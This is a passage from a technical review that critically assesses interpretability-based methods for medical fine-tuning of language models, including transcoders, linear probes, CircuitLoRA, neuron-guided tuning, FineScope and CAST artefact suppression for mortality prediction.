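First, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 24,000 medical questions and diagnostic cases while keeping its attention weights frozen, so all the changes occurred in the blocks that transcoders imitate. Second, they took existing transcoders for the original model and trained them further, first on the same medical data and then on a small sample of general transcoder training data. Adapting the transcoders took 1 million tokens and 0.2 hours on an H100 GPU, compared with about 1 billion tokens and 210 hours for training from scratch, hence the claimed 1,000-fold saving.

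Adapting transcoders saves training only if the originals already exist. Tan and colleagues claim that the adapted transcoders are about as accurate as new ones, but their figures for new ones come from an 18-layer Anthropic model, whereas Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers. They didn't train new transcoders for the medical Gemma, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

Freezing attention did not reduce accuracy in this experiment. On a test of uncommon clinical cases, the original Gemma scored 50.79 per cent, the model with frozen attention scored 52.27 and a fully fine-tuned model scored 50.06. The fully fine-tuned model is a weak baseline because it did worse than the original, perhaps because of poor training settings, and the differences between all three scores could be noise. Llama 3.2 3B, a slightly larger general model, scored 60.5 with no medical tuning.

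Tan and colleagues then used attribution graphs to compare how the original and tuned models reach a diagnosis. They describe two mechanisms that operate in parallel: pattern matching, which links symptoms directly to a disease, and multi-hop reasoning, which links them through intermediate concepts. When the original model read about a patient with fever, weight loss and thrush, pattern matching pointed correctly to HIV. But a stronger, incorrect chain led from fever through flu and pneumococcal infection to tuberculosis, which pneumococcus doesn't cause. After tuning, the main chain led from viruses and pathogens through opportunistic infections and immune deficiency to HIV, and the model gave the right answer.

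The researchers overstate this when they describe it as a move "toward genuine causal understanding". The reasoning chains come from case studies, and the researchers labelled correct and incorrect reasoning latents by hand in only ten cases. They also grouped similar latents under one name, so the tidy chain in the diagram partly reflects their choices. They don't report switching off the "immune deficiency" latents to see whether the model would stop diagnosing HIV.

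The method itself is also a problem, because the first stage of adaptation trains the transcoders to produce the correct medical answers rather than to imitate the tuned model. A transcoder could therefore learn a sensible route to the answer "HIV" that the model doesn't use. The later stage does train it to imitate the model, but on far less data than a new transcoder would get. Tan and colleagues report that the tuned model activates more medical latents than the original, but they measured the two models with different transcoders, and only one set had been trained on medical data.

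It is uncertain whether the findings apply to models tuned in the ordinary way. Tan and colleagues didn't adapt transcoders to their fully fine-tuned model. The attention weights changed in the medical models that Tanwar and colleagues studied, and many LoRA adapters, including Prasanth K's, change only those weights. Transcoders replace only the feed-forward blocks, so they would not directly explain a change in how attention connects "denies" with "chest pain".

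### Fourteen general and medical pairs

In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) compared 14 general vision-language models, which take both images and text, with their medical versions on questions about scans and pathology slides. They trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the correct answer from the activation at the last input token. If medical tuning makes the answer easier to read from a model's activations, the probes should score higher on the medical version.

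The medical model scored higher in eight of the 14 pairs, and the general model scored higher in the other six. The median difference was 0.1 percentage points in favour of the medical models, and 11 pairs differed by less than 2.5 points. MedGemma 4B scored 4.9 points lower than the general Gemma 4B. The largest gain was 11.3 points, for the 2-billion-parameter version of MediX-R1.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that MediX-R1 did better because its developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, rather than worked examples. However, its training data included the training sets of all three benchmarks. Neither fact fully explains the result. The MedVLThinker models also used reinforcement learning and gained only 1.2 to 2.2 points, while the MedMO models also trained on data from all three benchmarks and did slightly worse than their general versions.

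One comparison covered every layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and its medical version, MedVLThinker-7B. Accuracy for both started near 50 per cent, which is about chance on these mostly yes-or-no questions. At layer 8, the medical model was ahead by 71.4 to 69.1 per cent. The general model led from layer 9 and peaked at 80.4 per cent in layer 28, while the medical model peaked at 79.5 per cent in layer 22. Tuning may therefore have made some information available earlier without increasing the amount available later. The differences are small, though, and the medical model is 1.15 points ahead on average across all three benchmarks.

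The probes did use the images. When the researchers paired questions with the wrong images, accuracy fell by 6 to 18 points in the two models they checked. But the probes still got 66 to 69 per cent right, so much of the score comes from the wording of the questions. A linear probe can also miss knowledge that the model stores in a more complicated form. The results therefore show that medical tuning doesn't reliably make answers easier for a linear probe to read, but they don't rule out that it adds knowledge.

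They also suggest that the models often fail to use what they represent. A probe on the general Gemma 4B averaged 79.5 per cent, while prompting the model directly gave 57.1. This comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled examples and the prompted model was given none. In a fairer test, the researchers fine-tuned two models on the full training sets and trained the probe on only a subset of that data. The probe was still ahead on two of the three benchmarks, by 84.7 to 79.5 per cent on one and 70.3 to 59.5 on the other.

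### New knowledge or better use of old knowledge

In *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted medical exam questions into specialties and fine-tuned eight models with LoRA on one specialty at a time. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 65.5 per cent before tuning and between 69.3 and 72.8 per cent after it, depending on the specialty. On cardiology questions, the version trained on neurology scored 69.9 per cent and the version trained on cardiology scored 69.3. These scores suggest that fine-tuning does not mainly teach new facts, because if it did, training on cardiology should help most with cardiology.

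A gap of 0.6 points is too small to interpret with only 80 cardiology questions, but the lack of a clear advantage for cardiology training is informative. Yan and colleagues say that no specialty's own training data gave the best result, although their table shows that neurology training worked best for neurology. The general pattern held when they gave every specialty the same amount of training data. Shared vocabulary probably doesn't explain it, because only about a third of the clinical terms in one specialty's test questions appeared in another's training questions.

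Yan and colleagues also measured the probability that the model assigned to clinical terms. Training on any one of the six specialties raised the probability of terms from all six. A control model tuned on social-science questions gave these terms lower probabilities than the medically tuned models did. They conclude that fine-tuning shifts a model towards medicine in general and adds little specialist knowledge. The control rules out extra training as the cause of the higher probabilities, but some of the gain in accuracy may still come from practice with exam questions of any kind.

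Medical fine-tuning can also make a model worse. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B with its medical version, UltraMedical, which did worse on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms. An analysis of UltraMedical's components found no reorganisation of knowledge. The paper attributes the errors to too much weight on components that respond to jargon.

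Fine-tuning does add some new material to a model. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on medical exam questions could regenerate answer options that the researchers had removed. The models also became more accurate on unseen questions, but remembering a question's wording is different from learning medicine that applies to a new patient.

Fine-tuning on a modest amount of medical data seems mainly to redirect knowledge that a model already has. The best evidence is that training on one specialty helps with the others and that medical versions rarely make answers easier to read. The tuning vectors are small, which is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because a small change in weights can store new facts. Tanwar and colleagues propose using tuning vectors to choose which directions to train, but these results don't show which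 directions carry medical knowledge. A more direct test would be to fine-tune a model on facts that didn't exist when its original training ended, such as the doses and side effects of a newly approved drug, and then ask it about patients who need that drug.

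## Choosing which parts of a model and which data to train on

Ordinary LoRA adds an update of the same rank to every layer, although some layers probably need to change more than others. Researchers have tried to use a model's internals to decide which parts to train and which examples to train them on. Most of this work is on arithmetic, code or general exam questions. Of the four main methods, only Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning has a published test on biomedical text.

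### Circuits

A circuit is a graph of the components that a model uses for a task and the connections between them. The nodes are attention heads (the separate units of an attention block) and feed-forward blocks. An edge runs from one component to a later one that uses its output. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, any component can in principle affect any later one. Even a small model therefore has very many edges, and finding a circuit means finding the few that matter for the task.

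Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, looked for circuits that do arithmetic. They ran a model on pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as "12 + 7" and "12 − 7", and estimated the importance of each edge:

score = |(e_corrupted − e_clean) · g|

Here e is the signal that passes along the edge, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that signal, averaged over five points between the clean and corrupted versions. An edge scores highly if changing the prompt changes its signal and the loss is sensitive to that change. This approximates activation patching without a separate run for every edge. The researchers kept the top 5 per cent of edges as the circuit.

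On most tasks, the circuit alone reproduced more than 80 per cent of the full model's performance, both before and after fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the edges changed two to three times as fast as the nodes, and most of these changes were in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires components the model already has.

They built a training method, CircuitLoRA, on this observation:

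1. Fine-tune the model in the usual way.
2. Find the circuit in the original model and in the fine-tuned one.
3. Measure how much each edge's score changed, and combine the changes into a score for each layer.
4. Return to the original model and fine-tune it again, giving the five highest-scoring layers a larger LoRA rank than the rest.

### Results on arithmetic

The experiments used Pythia 1.4B, a small open model with 24 layers. In the main version of CircuitLoRA, the five chosen layers had rank 32 and the other 19 had rank 8. The control gave rank 32 to five randomly chosen layers instead. These are the averages over nine arithmetic tasks:

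| Training | LoRA rank | Share of weights trained (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | does not apply | 0 | 24.3 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 16 | 0.88 | 86.3 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 32 | 1.75 | 88.5 |
| Random layers | 32 in five layers, 8 elsewhere | 0.72 | 84.8 |
| CircuitLoRA | 32 in five layers, 8 elsewhere | 0.72 | 88.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | does not apply | 100 | 87.1 |

CircuitLoRA beat ordinary LoRA of similar size by 2.5 points and the control with randomly chosen layers by 4.0 points. That control shows that uneven ranks don't help by themselves. Marinescu and colleagues' advice about medical layers still needs a similar test.

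The size of the gain is less certain. Five of the nine tasks are addition and subtraction with different ranges of numbers. One task, continuing number sequences, gained 8.8 points, and without it the average gain over ordinary LoRA falls to 1.7 points. On that task, the chosen layers had twice the learning rate that ordinary LoRA used, so training updated them in larger steps. The paper doesn't give the learning rates for the random layers. The researchers used the same held-out questions to find the circuits and to measure accuracy, so the test questions influenced the choice of layers.

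Wang and colleagues also report a version with ranks 64 and 32, which did slightly better. They say it trained 1.42 per cent of the weights, but that figure fits ranks of 64 and 16. If the printed ranks are right, it trained about 2.1 per cent, more than the ordinary LoRA they compare it with.

The comparison omits two simpler methods. One is to give the middle layers a larger rank, since most of the changes occurred there, without looking for a circuit. The other is AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the ranks during a single training run. The researchers used AdaLoRA to study how circuits change, but didn't compare its accuracy with CircuitLoRA's.

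### The cost of training twice

CircuitLoRA still requires an initial fine-tuning run, because the second circuit can only be found using the fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues' efficiency claim is about the number of weights in the final adapter, which is about 10.2 million, against 12.6 million for ordinary LoRA at rank 16. The adapter takes less storage, but the whole procedure doesn't take less computation.

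On one of the addition tasks, CircuitLoRA would take roughly 2.6 times as much computation as ordinary LoRA. Ordinary LoRA goes through 4,000 training examples four times, which makes 16,000 training steps if each example counts as one. CircuitLoRA needs two such runs, or 32,000 steps. It also needs five gradient calculations per example to find each circuit, so using all 1,000 held-out examples for both circuits would add another 10,000, for a total of 42,000. A single run of ordinary LoRA at rank 32 was only 0.2 points less accurate on average than CircuitLoRA, so ordinary LoRA looks like the better choice unless the adapter has to be very small.

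The extra work would matter less if developers could reuse circuits. Wang and colleagues tested this on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. They combined a circuit for addition and subtraction with one for multiplication and division, and used the combined circuit to choose the layers. Accuracy was 65.5 per cent, compared with 67.2 using the two-step task's own circuit, 62.3 with random layers and 64.7 with ordinary LoRA at rank 32. A hospital might similarly hope to combine circuits for reading laboratory results and choosing doses, but clinical tasks may not divide as neatly as arithmetic.

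### Neurons for one programming language

Some methods choose individual neurons rather than whole layers. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) looked for neurons specific to one programming language. They scored each neuron for each language by multiplying the size of its activation by the size of the loss gradient and averaging the result over code in that language. A neuron could count as specific to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other.

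Ablation gave good evidence that some of these neurons are specialised. Switching off 315 Go neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reduced the share of Go problems the model solved within three attempts from 34.8 to 4.3 per cent. On Python problems, the share fell only from 46.3 to 44.5 per cent. When the researchers switched off 315 random neurons instead, the model still solved 32.9 per cent of the Go problems. Tanwar and colleagues' medical experiment had neither control.

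Some neurons matter for more than one subject. Switching off the Python neurons also reduced the JavaScript score from 40.9 to 9.2 per cent. Yan and colleagues found that training on one medical specialty helps with the others, so specialties may overlap even more.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on one language at a time, updating only the parts that contained that language's neurons. The paper describes these parts as whole weight matrices, but the share of weights it gives for Go, 0.03 per cent, is smaller than any single attention or feed-forward matrix in the model. The training may therefore have changed only the neurons' own weights.

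The neuron-guided model solved 46 per cent of the Python problems, compared with 42 per cent for LoRA and 36 per cent before training. On JavaScript, LoRA solved 52 per cent and the neuron-guided model 44 per cent. All the scores are even numbers, which suggests that the test had 50 problems per language. If so, the neuron-guided model's lead on Python was only two problems.

The stronger claim is that the method causes less forgetting, the loss of old abilities during fine-tuning. Scores on languages the researchers hadn't trained on fell by an average of 2.6 per cent with their method and 7.0 per cent with LoRA. But LoRA trained more weights in every case, and the researchers didn't compare their method with training the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Changing fewer weights may be enough to explain the difference.

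### Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning*, use a different rule to choose neurons. They run the training examples through the model and record each feed-forward neuron's activation at the last token. For each neuron, they divide the standard deviation of its activations by their average:

R = σ / μ

The method trains only the neurons that are active and have an R below 0.10, and freezes the rest. A neuron with an average activation of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an R of 0.05, so it is trained. If its standard deviation were 0.5, its R would be 0.25 and it would be frozen.

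Later in training, the method adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's activations:

L = L_answers + ‖ω − C‖²

L_answers is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, ω is the model's current neuron activations, and C is the original model's average activations on examples from the field. The penalty starts once the ordinary loss falls below 0.04.

The biomedical test used BioInstruct, a set of 25,005 instructions and answers. The researchers trained on nine-tenths of it and tested on the rest. They also measured forgetting with the average score on three general tests, which cover knowledge, reasoning and questions in several languages. In this table, the number before each slash is the BioInstruct score and the number after it is the general score:

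| Trained parts | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 / 68.6 | 27.5 / 66.9 | 21.4 / 60.6 |
| All weights | 40.2 / 58.1 | 40.6 / 49.0 | 38.1 / 12.8 |
| Random neurons | 32.1 / 62.9 | 29.4 / 52.5 | 25.0 / 24.3 |
| Selected neurons | 41.7 / 66.7 | 41.5 / 58.7 | 39.2 / 29.5 |
| Selected neurons, with penalty | 42.3 / 65.3 | 42.2 / 56.8 | 39.6 / 30.8 |

Training the selected neurons gave slightly better BioInstruct scores than training the whole model, and caused much less forgetting. Training random neurons gave far worse BioInstruct scores. This doesn't show that the selected neurons are specific to biomedicine, because the selection rule involves no comparison between biomedical and other text, so a neuron that responds steadily to all English text would also be selected.

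The random control is also weak because many random neurons are probably inactive on most examples, and training changes the weights of inactive neurons very little. A fairer control would use random neurons that are about as active as the selected ones, or neurons selected for a different task, such as mathematics.

The BioInstruct score is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer, so it doesn't measure whether the answer is medically correct either. "Give 50 mg daily" scores 0.75 against the reference "Give 5 mg daily", although it recommends ten times the dose. A two-point gain could come from copying the style of the reference answers more closely.

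Biomedical fine-tuning can greatly lower a model's general scores. Wu and colleagues report that training all the weights on BioInstruct lowered scores on college biology questions by 50.7 points. Much of this drop seems to come from a bias towards answering "B" rather than from lost knowledge, because the share of questions answered "B" rose from 23.9 to 71.5 per cent. With Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning, the fall was at most 2 points in two of the models and 5.3 in Mistral, although Mistral's overall general score still dropped by about half.

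Ordinary LoRA already prevents most of this forgetting. On Qwen, LoRA scored 39.6 on BioInstruct and 64.7 on the general tests, while a variant called DoRA scored 41.2 and 65.0. The full neuron-guided method scored 42.3 and 65.3, only 1.1 and 0.3 points above DoRA.

The method is also slower than full fine-tuning. Training only the selected neurons took 15 per cent longer on BioInstruct, and training them with the penalty took nearly twice as long. (The paper's text gives the average time with the penalty as 92 per cent of full fine-tuning, but its table shows 92 per cent more.) The penalty also lowered the general scores of Qwen and Llama, although it is meant to protect general knowledge. For most purposes, training the selected neurons without the penalty seems more sensible.

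### Choosing examples when there are few

Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning can also choose the training data. It averages each example's activation over the selected neurons, ranks the examples by this score and keeps those in the middle, on the assumption that they are typical and that examples with extreme scores are more likely to be noisy. Qwen scored 40.4 when only the selected neurons were trained, using 10 per cent of BioInstruct chosen this way. Full fine-tuning on all the data scored 40.2 and took about five times as long.

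The method helped most when the training set was small. With 1 per cent of the data, or about 225 examples, its lead over full fine-tuning was 2.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for Llama and 5.9 for Mistral. With all the data, the leads were 2.1, 1.6 and 1.5. This might be promising for rare diseases, where a hospital may have only a few hundred cases.

However, much of the advantage came from choosing the examples well. Full fine-tuning on the chosen 1 per cent scored higher than full fine-tuning on a random 1 per cent, by 2.2 points for Qwen, 3.3 for Llama and 2.8 for Mistral. The method chose from about 22,500 examples with answers. A hospital with only 225 cases of a rare disease would need to use all of them, and could expect only the remaining gain of about 0.4 points for Qwen, 1.3 for Llama and 3.1 for Mistral.

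FineScope, the method that Bhattacharyya, Lee and colleagues (2025) present in *FineScope*, is designed for a developer who starts with about ten examples. It uses SAEs to search a large collection for similar ones. For each candidate x, it compares the latent strengths h(x) with those of every starting example t and keeps the highest similarity:

s(x) = max over t of cos(h(x), h(t))

FineScope selects the highest-scoring candidates as training data and also uses them to prune the model, removing the blocks that matter least for the chosen field. It then uses LoRA to fine-tune the pruned model on answers from the unpruned model.

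The researchers tested FineScope on science, social science, humanities, mathematics and code, but not on medicine. Pruning removed about 30 per cent of the weights and greatly reduced performance. On social-science questions, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 49.6 to 31.3 per cent, and fine-tuning on roughly 2,400 selected examples raised it to 41.1. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised it slightly less, to 39.9, despite using much more data. Without pruning, FineScope raised the score from 49.6 to 51.7.

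To check whether the SAEs were necessary, Bhattacharyya and colleagues repeated the search with an ordinary sentence-embedding model, which turns a text into a vector that reflects its meaning. The SAE versions did better in all 18 comparisons, which covered three models, with and without pruning, in three fields. Their average lead ranged from 0.6 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. This is fairly consistent evidence that a model's own activations are useful for finding training data. FineScope compares the whole list of latent strengths without naming the concepts, so nobody needs to understand the latents to use it.

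A search like this could help with rare diseases if a few relevant cases are scattered among millions of other documents. But it always returns the closest matches, even if the collection contains no cases of the disease. Searching with ten notes about a rare metabolic disorder might return hundreds about more common illnesses with the same symptoms, and training on those could make the model more likely to miss the disorder. The answers used for training come from the unpruned model, so if that model doesn't recognise the disease, the smaller one will learn its mistakes.

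## Removing hospital-note artefacts during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach a model to rely on misleading patterns even when the examples are well chosen. Hospital notes contain a lot of text that has little to do with the patient, such as template headings, rows of dashes and placeholders for deleted names. Suppose a cancer ward separates the sections of its notes with dashes and other wards don't. Cancer patients die more often than most patients, so a model can learn to predict death from the dashes.

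The model will also do well on new notes from the same hospital, because the ward still uses the same template. Its predictions will get worse if the ward changes the template, or if another hospital that puts dashes in every note starts using the model. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of it.

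In August 2026, Mu and Chen published CAST (Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning), a method meant to stop models from learning to rely on artefacts in hospital notes, which are features of the document that don't reflect the patient's condition. They look for latents that respond to artefacts and subtract those latents from the activations during fine-tuning. CAST builds on concept ablation fine-tuning, a general method for removing unwanted concepts while a model trains.

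### Predicting death after discharge

The notes come from *LCD Benchmark*, for which Yoon, Chen and colleagues collected 49,832 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV and recorded whether each patient died within 30 days of leaving hospital. All the patients had spent time in intensive care, and the benchmark excludes those who died in hospital or went to a hospice. 1,830 of the notes (3.7 per cent) belong to patients who died within the 30 days.

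Some of the recorded outcomes are probably wrong, because the dates of death come from a Massachusetts registry that can't trace people who left the state. In one check, three models predicted death for the same 18 patients recorded as having survived. Three of these patients had no recorded date of death, and a critical-care physician judged them severely ill and unlikely to have lived long.

The same three models also agreed on 29 patients who did die. Every one of those notes mentioned comfort care or an order not to resuscitate or intubate. These mentions reflect the patient's condition, so they aren't artefacts, but a prediction based on them gives doctors little new information.

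Mu and Chen tested CAST on ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, which have roughly 110 million and 150 million weights. Both are encoders, transformers that classify text but don't write it. ClinicalBERT has 12 layers and reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so a typical note of about 4,000 tokens has to be split into pieces. Both models are much smaller than the language models in the earlier experiments, and the results may not apply to larger ones.

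### Finding the artefact latents

The researchers first trained SAEs on 200,000 notes, 120,000 from MIMIC-III and 80,000 from MIMIC-IV. The standard SAE has 8,192 latents. They compared three designs. TopK keeps the 64 strongest latents for each token, while BatchTopK sets the limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. Matryoshka trains nested groups of latents, so the small groups tend to learn broad concepts and the larger ones tend to add detail.

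They then showed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, the ten passages that activated each latent most strongly. Gemini described the latent, assigned it to one of seven categories and labelled it as related or unrelated to mortality. The researchers ran this procedure three times. CAST suppresses a latent only if all three runs label it as an artefact of formatting or de-identification and as unrelated to mortality. Only 44 to 51 per cent of the latents labelled as artefacts in at least one run met this standard.

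The suppressed latents typically respond to line breaks, semicolons between list items, and placeholders for deleted names and dates. Suppressing the placeholder latents is reasonable because a hospital's live notes contain real names instead. But the published examples use MIMIC-III's bracketed format, whereas MIMIC-IV marks deletions with underscores, so the placeholder latents may rarely activate on the MIMIC-IV notes used for fine-tuning.

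Requiring three matching labels makes CAST more cautious, but the labels can still be wrong because the same model reads the same passages each time and can repeat its mistake. The model also seems to apply the mortality label too readily, giving it to between 71 and 80 per cent of the latents, so CAST probably misses many artefacts. It may also suppress useful information. One suppressed latent responds to ticked boxes, but its example passage records whether staff had considered a service for the patient, which could be relevant to the patient's prospects.

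### Subtracting them from the activation

For each token, CAST subtracts what the artefact latents contribute to the activation:

x′ = x − Σ hⱼDⱼ

The sum covers only the artefact latents. As before, hⱼ is the strength of latent j and Dⱼ is its decoder direction. The researchers then train the layers above to predict death from x′ instead of x.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the activation x is (1.9, 2.3). The SAE finds a "metastatic cancer" latent with strength 2 and direction (0.8, 0.6), and a "deleted date" latent with strength 1 and direction (0, 1). Together they reconstruct x as (1.6, 2.2), leaving an error of (0.3, 0.1). CAST subtracts the "deleted date" contribution, 1 × (0, 1), from the original x and gets (1.9, 1.3).

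The alternative is to replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, leaving out the date latent. That would give (1.6, 1.2) and lose the (0.3, 0.1) that the SAE did not capture. Some of that remainder could be clinical information, and the loss would affect every token, including those without artefacts. Subtraction keeps the remainder and leaves a token unchanged if no artefact latent is active on it, but it also keeps any part of an artefact that the SAE missed.

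Subtraction can also come too late. By layer 11, attention may already have carried information about a row of dashes to other tokens, where latents with clinical labels could represent it. The layers above could then learn the shortcut from those latents.

### Results in both directions

Mu and Chen compared CAST with ordinary fine-tuning of the same upper layers, and with ordinary fine-tuning after deleting the visible artefacts from the text. These are the AUROCs on 7,568 MIMIC-IV test notes:

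| Model and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from text | CAST, TopK | CAST, BatchTopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.843 | 0.838 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.841 | 0.842 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.865 | 0.864 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

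CAST improved ClinicalBERT in every setting. The largest gain was at layer 11, where AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.858. Deleting the artefacts from the text produced most of that gain without an SAE, but it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in the other three rows, so it isn't a reliable substitute for CAST.

For Longformer, only one of the six CAST versions beat ordinary fine-tuning. All three versions at layer 8 did slightly worse.

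The gain for ClinicalBERT at layer 11 is partly due to a weak baseline, because the model has few or no layers left to train above that point. In a further experiment at layer 4, ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.842 and the two CAST versions reached 0.851 and 0.854. Training from an earlier layer removes more than a third of the original gap.

To test whether the differences could be due to chance, the researchers used a paired bootstrap, comparing CAST with ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 random samples drawn with replacement from the test notes. Only about 260 of the test patients died, so a few of them can noticeably change a score. Of the eight comparisons using TopK or Matryoshka, four showed a significant improvement in AUROC: TopK at layer 11 in both models, and both designs at layer 8 in ClinicalBERT. In Longformer at layer 11, the Matryoshka version had a one-sided p-value of 0.998,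 so a test in the opposite direction would have found it significantly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

None of the eight showed a significant improvement in PR-AUC. This metric summarises the trade-off between catching deaths and raising false alarms, and is often more informative than AUROC for rare outcomes. The published tests also don't compare CAST with deleting the artefacts from the text. The two methods differed by only 0.003 for ClinicalBERT at layer 11, which is probably too small to matter.

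A bootstrap on the test notes also can't measure how much the result varies between training runs, and the researchers trained each model with only one random seed. Training one model with several seeds, both with and without CAST, would measure this variation.

### Thresholds and risk estimates

Some of CAST's largest gains are in F1, the combined measure of precision and recall. In Longformer at layer 11, TopK CAST raised F1 from 0.176 to 0.279 when any risk above 50 per cent counted as a predicted death. But when the researchers instead chose the best threshold on separate validation notes, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.329 and CAST 0.341. None of the eight bootstrap comparisons showed a significant improvement in F1 with a chosen threshold.

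The 50 per cent threshold works badly because the models greatly overestimate risk. The training loss gives each death about 26 times the weight of a survival, which stops the models from predicting that everyone survives but also raises their risk estimates. CAST reduced the overestimation in most settings, and Mu and Chen present better risk estimates as one of its main benefits.

They measured this partly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where lower is better. The best CAST model scored 0.051, compared with 0.082 for the matching baseline. Giving every patient the same 3.5 per cent risk would score about 0.033, which is better than either model, even though it couldn't tell patients apart. The models' risk estimates are therefore still far off. Developers normally fix such errors by rescaling the predicted risks on validation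 data, which takes little work and leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. A fair comparison would rescale both models' predictions first.

### Competing methods

The study also includes two simpler ways to use the SAEs. One of them, SAE-Probe, adds up each latent's activation over the whole text and trains a linear classifier on the totals, while the model and the SAE stay fixed. The method comes from Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), who reported in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that classifiers built on SAE latents could transfer to toxic text in other languages without retraining.

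SAE-Probe did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in all 12 combinations of model, layer and SAE design, with AUROCs from 0.667 to 0.827. The length of the notes may be one reason. A 5,000-token note with 64 active latents per token produces 320,000 activations spread over 8,192 latents, so nearly every latent is active somewhere in nearly every note. Summing the activations also discards their order. Another possible reason is that SAE latents lose information. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that probes on SAE latents generalise to unfamiliar data substantially worse than probes on raw activations.

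Self-Regul, the other method, subtracts the artefact latents from a fixed summary of the note. It then trains a linear classifier with a penalty for relying on the artefact directions. It never trains the encoder, yet for ClinicalBERT it scored between 0.835 and 0.839, better than ordinary fine-tuning at either layer 8 or layer 11. This could mean removing artefacts helps, or fine-tuning was not working well. A linear classifier on the same summary with the artefacts left in would help distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't report one.

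CAST's scores are less impressive next to those of other models. *CLSGen* (Yoon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.859 on the same benchmark for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. A convolutional neural network, a much simpler model that looks for short patterns of words, scored 0.858 after training from scratch. The best ClinicalBERT result with CAST was also 0.858, although the best Longformer result was higher, at 0.874. The convolutional network's F1 at a 50 per cent threshold had a standard deviation of 0.046 between training runs, which is larger than ClinicalBERT's gain of 0.036 from CAST at layer 11. ClinicalBERT could vary less, but a single run can't show whether its gain is larger than chance variation.

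GPT-4, with no training on the task, had an F1 of 0.324, compared with 0.323 for the best CAST setting at the 50 per cent threshold. GPT-4 is also an old model now. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that newer general models predicted death in hospital from notes written in the first 24 hours better than fine-tuned encoders did. DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.908 and GPT-5 had 0.898, compared with 0.880 for the best fine-tuned encoder. The task is different, so this doesn't show that newer general models would beat CAST on discharge notes, but a developer should try them before training an SAE. A small encoder still costs less to run and is easier to keep inside a hospital.

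### Clinical latents against artefact latents

CAST might help because removing any set of latents stops the model from fitting the training notes too closely. To test this, Mu and Chen fine-tuned ClinicalBERT while blocking either artefact latents or the same number of mortality-related latents at layer 11. Blocking the artefact latents improved F1 and PR-AUC, while blocking the mortality-related latents made both worse.

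This is the best evidence that the labels matter. About 79 per cent of the latents at that layer have the mortality label, so if the researchers chose from them without regard to importance, the control is close to removing random latents and is stronger than its name suggests.

The two sets may still differ in how active they are, which was also a weakness of the random control for Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning. The result also doesn't show that the model had been using the artefacts as shortcuts, because removing uninformative parts of the activation could make training easier even if the model never relied on them.

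### Tracing a prediction to its concepts

CAST also gives each latent an attribution score, which estimates how much the latent raised or lowered the predicted risk for a particular patient. Leaving out the details of combining tokens, the score is:

Aⱼ = hⱼ(Dⱼ · g)

Here g is the gradient of the model's raw score for death with respect to the activation. Each number in g is the rate at which the score changes as the matching number in the activation rises slightly. In the earlier example, the metastatic cancer latent had strength 2 and direction (0.8, 0.6). If g is (0.5, 0.5), then D · g is 0.7 and the attribution score is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, so removing the latent should lower the raw score by about 1.4.

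The estimate is exact only if the rest of the model is linear. Ablating each latent gives the exact effect, but doing this for thousands of latents on every note would be slow. The researchers therefore compared the two methods on 30 notes, using about 180 latents per note. The average rank correlation was 0.976, where 1 would mean that both methods put the latents in the same order. The estimated effect sizes were less accurate, with an average relative error of 38 per cent. A clinician could trust the score to show which latents mattered most to the model, but not exactly how much each one mattered. The researchers excluded notes with a predicted risk below 5 per cent or above 95 per cent, so the check doesn't cover the model's most confident predictions.

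Accurate attribution doesn't help much if the label on the latent is wrong. Mu and Chen report that the main influences on ClinicalBERT are clinically plausible, with palliative care and COPD (a chronic lung disease) raising the risk and independent walking lowering it. But the example passage for the COPD latent mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, and doesn't mention the lungs. It looks like standard advice on when to call a doctor. If so, one of the model's most influential latents responds to the kind of template text that CAST should remove, not to a clinical concept.

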